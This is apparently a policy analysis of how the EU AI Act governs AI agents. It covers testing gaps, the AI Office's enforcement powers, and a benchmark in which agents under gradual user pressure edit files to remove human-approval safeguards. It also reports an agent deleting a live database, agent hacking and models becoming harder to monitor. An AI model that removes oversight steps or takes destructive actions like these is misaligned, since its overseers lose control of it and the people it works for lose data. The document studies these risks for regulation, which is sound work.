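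An agent can acquire and discard a tool within hours, so a new assessment after every unexpected change would be unworkable. The practical option is for the provider to decide in advance what the agent may change, test it within those limits and block all other changes. Article 12 also requires the logs to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification.

### Manipulation and disclosure

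Two sets of rules apply to agents whether or not they are high-risk. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's decision in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The bans apply whether the distortion is the AI's objective or only its effect, so a provider may breach them without intending the agent to manipulate anyone.

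Article 5's bans would not apply if the Venice agent invented a countdown to sell a room for €20 more, because the harm would be too small, but they could apply to an agent that pressed a confused pensioner into a ruinous loan. The European Commission writes that providers may need to design safeguards into agents to comply with these bans. Article 5 doesn't require testing, but in practice a provider will have to do some to know whether its safeguards work.

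Under Article 50(1), people must be told that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines extend this duty to agents that make bookings, so the Venice agent would have to identify itself as an AI to a hotel receptionist on the telephone as well as to its user. Article 50(2) also requires a machine-readable mark on generated content. For some systems already on the market, this duty began only on 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

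### The agent that nobody has to test

Suppose the start-up behind the Venice agent builds it on a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that is

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The model is general-purpose but well below the threshold for systemic risk. Unless its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or the Commission designates it, Article 55 does not apply, so its developer has no duty to evaluate it for dangerous behaviour. At most, Article 53 requires the developer to document its testing, but it does not specify any safety tests. The agent is not high-risk, so Article 9 does not bind the start-up either. Nobody in the chain has a general duty under the Act to test whether the agent is safe.

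Stronger models do not close this gap completely. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, according to the paper, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Annex III does not list shopkeeping agents, and the lab's duties for a systemic-risk model concern harm on a far larger scale. Some failures that fall between these two sets of rules are expensive. Bisconti and colleagues cite reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, when nobody was supposed to change the code.

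Other rules may still apply. Recital 166 of the Act refers to the EU's general product safety regulation as a safety net for products with AI that is not high-risk, but it is debatable how well that regulation covers software sold as an online service. Article 95 encourages providers to adopt some of the high-risk requirements voluntarily. A customer that loses a database can also sue.

There is a good argument for leaving the gap open. Mandatory testing of every agent would burden the makers of simple shopping-list and calendar assistants, and lawmakers deliberately reserved the expensive duties for uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. But intended purpose is a poor guide to the harm an agent can do. Two coding agents marketed identically belong to the same legal class, even if one can only suggest changes and the other can delete a company's data and its backups.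 Under the draft guidelines, a seller that advertises an assistant for everything may also have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that sells the same software only to programmers avoids them.

### What *Boiling the Frog* measured

Bisconti and colleagues tested how office agents behave when a harmful request arrives gradually. Of the benchmark's 157 scenarios, 135 contain at least one harmful request and 22 contain only harmless ones. In each, a simulated employee works with an agent that can list, read and write files in an isolated workspace. One scenario concerns a company's software release rules.

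1. The user asks the agent to summarise the files and explain the approval process.
2. The agent makes a legitimate edit, raising a minimum test requirement from 80% to 90%.
3. The user mentions a deadline and asks what is slowing down the release.
4. The user asks the agent to weaken or remove the requirement for human approval.
5. Automatic checks, with help from a separate language model, determine whether the file is now in an unsafe state. The agent's reply does not count.

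Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. The rate was lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 20.5%, and highest for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 92.9%. Unclear results counted as failed attacks, so the true rates could be somewhat higher. The attack succeeded most often in the loss-of-control category, which includes scenarios like the one above. The success rate there was 93.3% overall and at least 70% for every model.

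That last figure rests on few scenarios. The rates for individual models are all multiples of ten, which is consistent with ten scenarios per model and would mean 84 successful attacks in 90 attempts. Bisconti and colleagues ran each scenario only once per model. They acknowledge that some of the edits look like ordinary office work, so a model may not recognise them as dangerous. Removing an approval step can be proper if the person asking has the authority to do it.

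An agent that does nothing would pass such a test, so Bisconti and colleagues added a second measure, the Safe Agency Score:

score = share of harmless tasks completed × (rate of harmless changes − rate of unsafe changes)

The score is zero if the difference is negative. GPT-5.3 Codex scored highest, at 68.5%. But when Bisconti and colleagues ran the same model in a different scaffold, based on OpenAI's Codex product, its attack rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%. Its Safe Agency Score also fell, to 0.6%, because it made almost none of the harmless edits either. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an attack rate above 90% in all three scaffolds. A provider could not have predicted from a test of the model alone which of these patterns its product would show.

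### From test scores to legal duties

Bisconti and colleagues conclude from these results, among other things, that the European Commission's draft could make all general-purpose AI models high-risk, because it treats AI systems that work through linked actions as a single high-risk system. This is wrong for two reasons. Under Article 6, only systems can be high-risk, not models. And paragraph 75 of the draft applies the rule only if the linked parts "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

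Bisconti and colleagues have a stronger argument in the hiring example. They conclude that a company that markets a general-purpose agent without consistently excluding recruitment has the provider's duties, even though an employee of the customer started the sorting. That follows from paragraph 12 of the draft, provided the final version keeps it.

Bisconti and colleagues' reading of the individual requirements is also mostly persuasive. Gradual pressure is a foreseeable way for people to misuse an office agent, so the provider of a high-risk agent should test for it under Article 9. A safeguard that the agent can edit is poor human oversight. They recommend keeping safeguards outside the files the agent can write to, and suggest that fairly standard filters and approval steps would stop many of the attacks.

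A single unsafe file does not prove a breach of the law, because Article 9 allows a residual risk that the provider has judged acceptable. Bisconti and colleagues move too quickly to a breach when they treat the file as evidence that the provider's quality management is deficient. Most of their tests also used their own minimal scaffold, which no provider has sold for a high-risk purpose. Their legal analysis gives totals of 42.6% overall and 94.0% for loss of control, which are slightly different from those in the main results, but not enough to affect the argument.

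They also describe the loss-of-control result as falling short of the Code of Practice. The Code sets no maximum attack rate, but a signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to take a result like this seriously in its risk assessment. The law does not require other providers to do this kind of testing, but the benchmark shows what they could learn from it.

### Several agents at once

The furniture maker might use three agents instead of one. The first extracts dates and qualifications from the CVs, the second sets aside files with "incomplete histories", and the third offers interviews to the remaining candidates. Each task sounds procedural, but together the agents reject people with career breaks.

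In paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would judge the three as a single system, because their joint output influences the decision on each applicant. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work. Under paragraph 76, a genuinely separable part that does not contribute to the decision, such as an agent that only books meeting rooms, can still be exempt.

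The Commission's paragraph 90 still needs rewording. It denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", but omits the condition that the whole must serve a high-risk purpose. It also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when the Commission presumably meant paragraph 75. Read literally, paragraph 90 could make an interview scheduler high-risk merely because it belonged to a group of agents.

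Paragraph 75 also does not settle who the provider is if the three agents come from different companies. Perhaps none of the sellers intended the agents to be combined. The furniture maker is the most plausible provider because it connected them and put the result into service for its own use, but it may know less about the agents than anyone else involved.

Hacker and Holweg propose regulating the layer that coordinates the agents. In this example, that would be the software that decides which agent sees a file, what it passes on and when a person has to approve. Whoever controls that software can log the whole process and stop it, which makes it an attractive place to put duties. The idea works less well when the agents have no common coordinator. If the Venice agent negotiates a room rate with a hotel's agent, each company controls only its half of the conversation.

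Testing each agent separately can miss how the agents affect each other. Suppose two agents check the applications, and each misses 10% of errors when tested alone. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors get past both, but if the second agent accepts whatever the first has approved, 10% do. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases.

Each scenario in *Boiling the Frog* has one user and one agent, so the paper does not measure how agents behave as a group. Bisconti and colleagues call for a benchmark with several agents and cite earlier research in which models that behaved acceptably alone failed as a group. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, so the provider of such a system should test the agents in the combination it sells. The Act contains no equivalent requirement for a group of agents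 that book trips or write code.

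## What the AI Office can demand and has done

The European Commission has been able to enforce the model duties in Chapter V since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider for information, evaluate the provider's model, require changes or the model's removal from the market, and impose fines. The Act divides these powers between the Commission and the AI Office, but the division has no practical effect because Article 3(47) treats references to the Office as references to the Commission. These powers all concern models and their providers, but to find out why an agent caused harm, investigators usually also need its scaffold, tools and logs.

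### Requests for information

The mildest power, in Article 91, lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act (European Commission, *Article 91*). The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

The words "any additional information" cover much of what investigators want to know about agents. To judge whether a lab's tests met Article 55, the Commission needs to know which scaffold the lab used, which tools the model could access and how long each run lasted. It may also need the trajectories. Even facts about an unreleased model can be relevant. For example, the Commission could ask OpenAI whether the research model in the Hugging Face breach shared a pre-training run with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the answer affects OpenAI's duties for Sol.

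Only the model's provider has to answer a request under Article 91, though. In case B, the Commission could ask the lab for its records of the Venice agent's calls to the model. Those records might show that the model requested a payment of €310, but not what the start-up's payment code did with the request, and the Commission can't use the article to get that code from the start-up. If the lab has deleted its records, or the start-up runs an open model on its own machines, the lab may have nothing useful to hand over.

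### Evaluating a model

The AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can test for compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requesting documents first, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

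The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which is binding and entered into force on 10 August. The access that the Commission requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can include:

- the API;
- the internal access that the lab's own employees have;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
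- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is in use.

The regulation does not mention agents or scaffolds, and it entitles the Commission to the necessary elements "of the general-purpose AI model". Testers with API access can still connect the model to their own scaffold, so they need the lab's scaffold only to examine the lab's product or reproduce a particular incident. In those cases, the lab could object that a scaffold is part of a system, not an element of the model. That objection would be weak if the lab's employees routinely ran the model inside an agent, because the Commission can request every level of access that those employees have.

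The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, which matter more for agent tests than for most other tests. Suppose testers run 100 agents in parallel for six hours, and each agent calls the model every five seconds. The agents would make 1,200 calls a minute, or 432,000 in total. If the lab allowed only 60 calls a minute, the same test would take 120 hours.

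The Commission may require the lab to switch off any logging that could track the tests. Otherwise, the lab could see the tasks and train the next version of its model to pass them.

In its feedback on the March 2026 draft of these rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, argued that deeper access allows much more rigorous evaluations. Access to the weights, for instance, would let testers train away a model's refusals before measuring how well it can hack. The final list allows for such access, but the Commission still has to ask for it in each decision.

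### Required measures, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 is oddly worded. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request providers to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

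The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to test. If a lab had tested its model only in a chat window, the Commission could not use that item to make the lab repeat the tests with tools. It could evaluate the model itself and then require mitigation, fine the lab for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model if that was necessary and appropriate. It could also discuss the problem with the lab and, if the lab offered mitigation measures, make them legally binding. For example, the lab might promise to keep its browser tool switched off until it had finished testing.

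Mitigation measures can affect agents even though the request goes to the model's provider. The Commission could ask the lab to withhold a tool, monitor its API for signs of hacking or cut off customers who misuse the model. Article 93 doesn't limit mitigation to changes in the model's parameters. But the Commission can't use the article to order the start-up in case B to disconnect a tool.

Withdrawal and recall are less targeted measures. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching the market, and recall includes disabling one that customers already have. Recalling a model offered through an API would presumably mean that the lab switches it off. Every agent that depended on the model would then stop working, including the Venice agent, even if the start-up had done nothing wrong. If the lab had released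 the weights for download, a recall could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026, when asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". He was restating an existing power and did not announce a plan to use it.

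### Fines and emergency orders

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties or for obstructing an investigation. Wilson Sonsini warns that companies risk fines if they ignore a request, give inaccurate information or refuse access to a model. A lab that concealed the record of an agent's actions during a test could therefore face a fine even if the test met the requirements of Article 55.

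Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years to act after the conduct ends. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding any time a case is before the Court of Justice.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and it finds an infringement at first sight. It could, for instance, prevent a lab from releasing a model. This power is useful because an agent can do a lot of damage in the months that an ordinary procedure takes. However, its legal basis is open to question. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which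 authorise it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A lab could argue before the Court of Justice that a ban on releasing a model goes well beyond such arrangements.

### Who supervises the agent

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, so no national authority can fine a lab for failing to test its model. Who supervises the agent depends on who built it. In case A, the AI Office alone supervises the lab's agent. Article 75(1), as worded in the Digital Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, extends this to an agent built by another company in the same corporate group, so a lab cannot move its agent to a national supervisor by having a subsidiary build it.

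There are exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and some other fields. The AI Office supervises any system built into a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

The Office has powers over the AI systems it supervises that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Under the new Article 75a, it can order a company to provide access to its AI system, explain the system, and keep any data needed for an investigation. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers clearly cover an agent's scaffold, tools and logs.

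| What investigators want | Case A: a lab's agent on its own model | Case B: a start-up's agent on a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's test results for the model | AI Office, from the lab | AI Office, from the lab |
| Access to the model for testing | AI Office, from the lab | AI Office, from the lab |
| The scaffold and its tools | AI Office, from the lab | National authority, from the start-up |
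| The agent's logs | AI Office, from the lab | National authority, from the start-up |
| Records held by a travel agency that uses the agent | National authority, from the agency | National authority, from the agency |

In case A, one regulator, the AI Office, can see nearly everything. If the lab's agent hacks a booking site, the Office can compare the agent's logs with what the lab wrote about the model's abilities in its Model Report. It may use information from an investigation of a system only for the purposes of the Act, which include enforcing Article 55. It must also state the subject and purpose of each inspection, so its legal position would be weaker if it inspected an office in Dublin over a missing AI disclosure to get evidence about model testing.

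The Office also decides whether to act in case A. If travellers in Austria complain about the lab's agent, the Austrian authority can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

Case B is more cumbersome because a national authority investigating the €310 booking can examine the start-up's scaffold but cannot itself enforce the lab's duties for the model. Under Article 88(2), it can ask the Commission to use its powers if this is necessary and proportionate. Article 75(3) gives national authorities a firmer right to information about a model, but only when they are investigating a high-risk system, which the Venice agent is not.

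The AI Office has the opposite problem if it suspects the lab's model and needs the start-up's logs. The Digital Omnibus requires national authorities to assist the Office, so the Office could ask one to obtain the logs. It is less clear whether the authority could compel the start-up to provide them solely for an investigation of the lab. The start-up may hand them over voluntarily, especially if it wants to show that the fault was in the model.

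A national authority normally supervises an office assistant built on another company's model. But if the assistant can be used for high-risk tasks such as hiring, and national authorities suspect it of breaking the rules, *Article 75*(2), which the Digital Omnibus left in place, requires them to cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it.

All this depends on capable national authorities. In its statement on the start of enforcement, the European Commission reminded member states to designate these authorities properly and give them adequate resources.

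### What the Office has asked so far

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, went to more than 30 providers. One track concerned the security and risks of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training content. According to Huxiu, the Commission has not published the full list of recipients.

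The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading because they were not so simple. The title could also suggest that replying is optional, because the new rules for AI systems let a company decline to answer a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, however, requires the provider to supply the information, so a lab that treated the letter as voluntary would be taking a considerable risk.

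The Commission's later statements show that it is interested in agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes Virkkunen as saying in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". According to the same report, the Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed after the summer's break-ins were insufficient. If the answers to formal requests are also insufficient, the Office can evaluate the models to check compliance.

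In November, Uuk reports, the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters especially for agents, because labs supervise them partly by reading the reasoning a model writes between steps. If that text becomes shorter or less informative, a monitor may notice an attack only when the agent carries it out.

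These questions show that the Commission considers agents' conduct relevant to the model duties. They do not prove that the Act covers every incident, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. A company can also answer a question without conceding that it had a duty to prevent or report the incident.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has gone beyond Article 91 to an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

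### Staff and outside testers

Checking a lab's answers takes people who can build and run good agent tests, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, as Stan reported in July. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures are not directly comparable, because evaluation is only one part of supervision.

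The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. The same law added to the Office's work by making it supervise the agents that labs build on their own models. The Office can recover some of its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems.

In its preliminary FAQ on agents, the European Commission mentions a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety, with a separate lot for evaluating the safety and security of agents. This is one of the few concrete steps it has taken specifically on agents. The implementing regulation lets the Commission choose evaluators through a procurement procedure, so a contractor could test a lab's model on the Commission's behalf.

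The Commission may struggle to find independent contractors. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider of general-purpose models in at least the previous 12 months, and organisations with experience of testing the most advanced models often gained it by working with the labs. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but a lab can object if it doubts the expert's independence. The Commission can also draw on the 60 members of its scientific panel without issuing a call for applications.

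### Dialogue or faster escalation

The European Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogue the Commission's "first tool of choice". In this dialogue, the AI Office talks with a provider about its practices and suggests improvements. The Office began these talks in 2025 and planned to intensify them after August 2026. It may use its formal powers if dialogue is not sufficient.

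Critics want the AI Office to move faster. In the open letter that Uuk describes, organisations including The Future Society and Pour Demain, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. They cite models with dangerous hacking abilities and attacks by AI on European IT systems. They also want independent checks of both evaluation results and compute figures.

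The AI Office has sound reasons to start with dialogue. A cooperative lab can explain in an afternoon what the Office might need months to establish through a contested procedure. The Act also requires the Office to request information before evaluating a model for compliance. And an early fine could lead to years of litigation over unsettled questions, such as whether the duties cover an unreleased research model.

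But dialogue is a poor way to verify agent tests. Documents alone cannot rule out that a test understated what the model can do, so someone has to run the model again with other tools and more time. The labs' incident reports also support outside checks, because Anthropic found its earlier break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records.

The critics' case is therefore stronger for evaluations than for immediate fines or recalls. An evaluation is not a penalty, and the Office can evaluate models with systemic risk without waiting for dialogue to fail. It could start by testing one widely used model with several scaffolds on the hacking tasks for which the lab has already reported results. If the Office's results differed greatly from the lab's, the Commission would have much better evidence for requiring changes than it could get from further letters.
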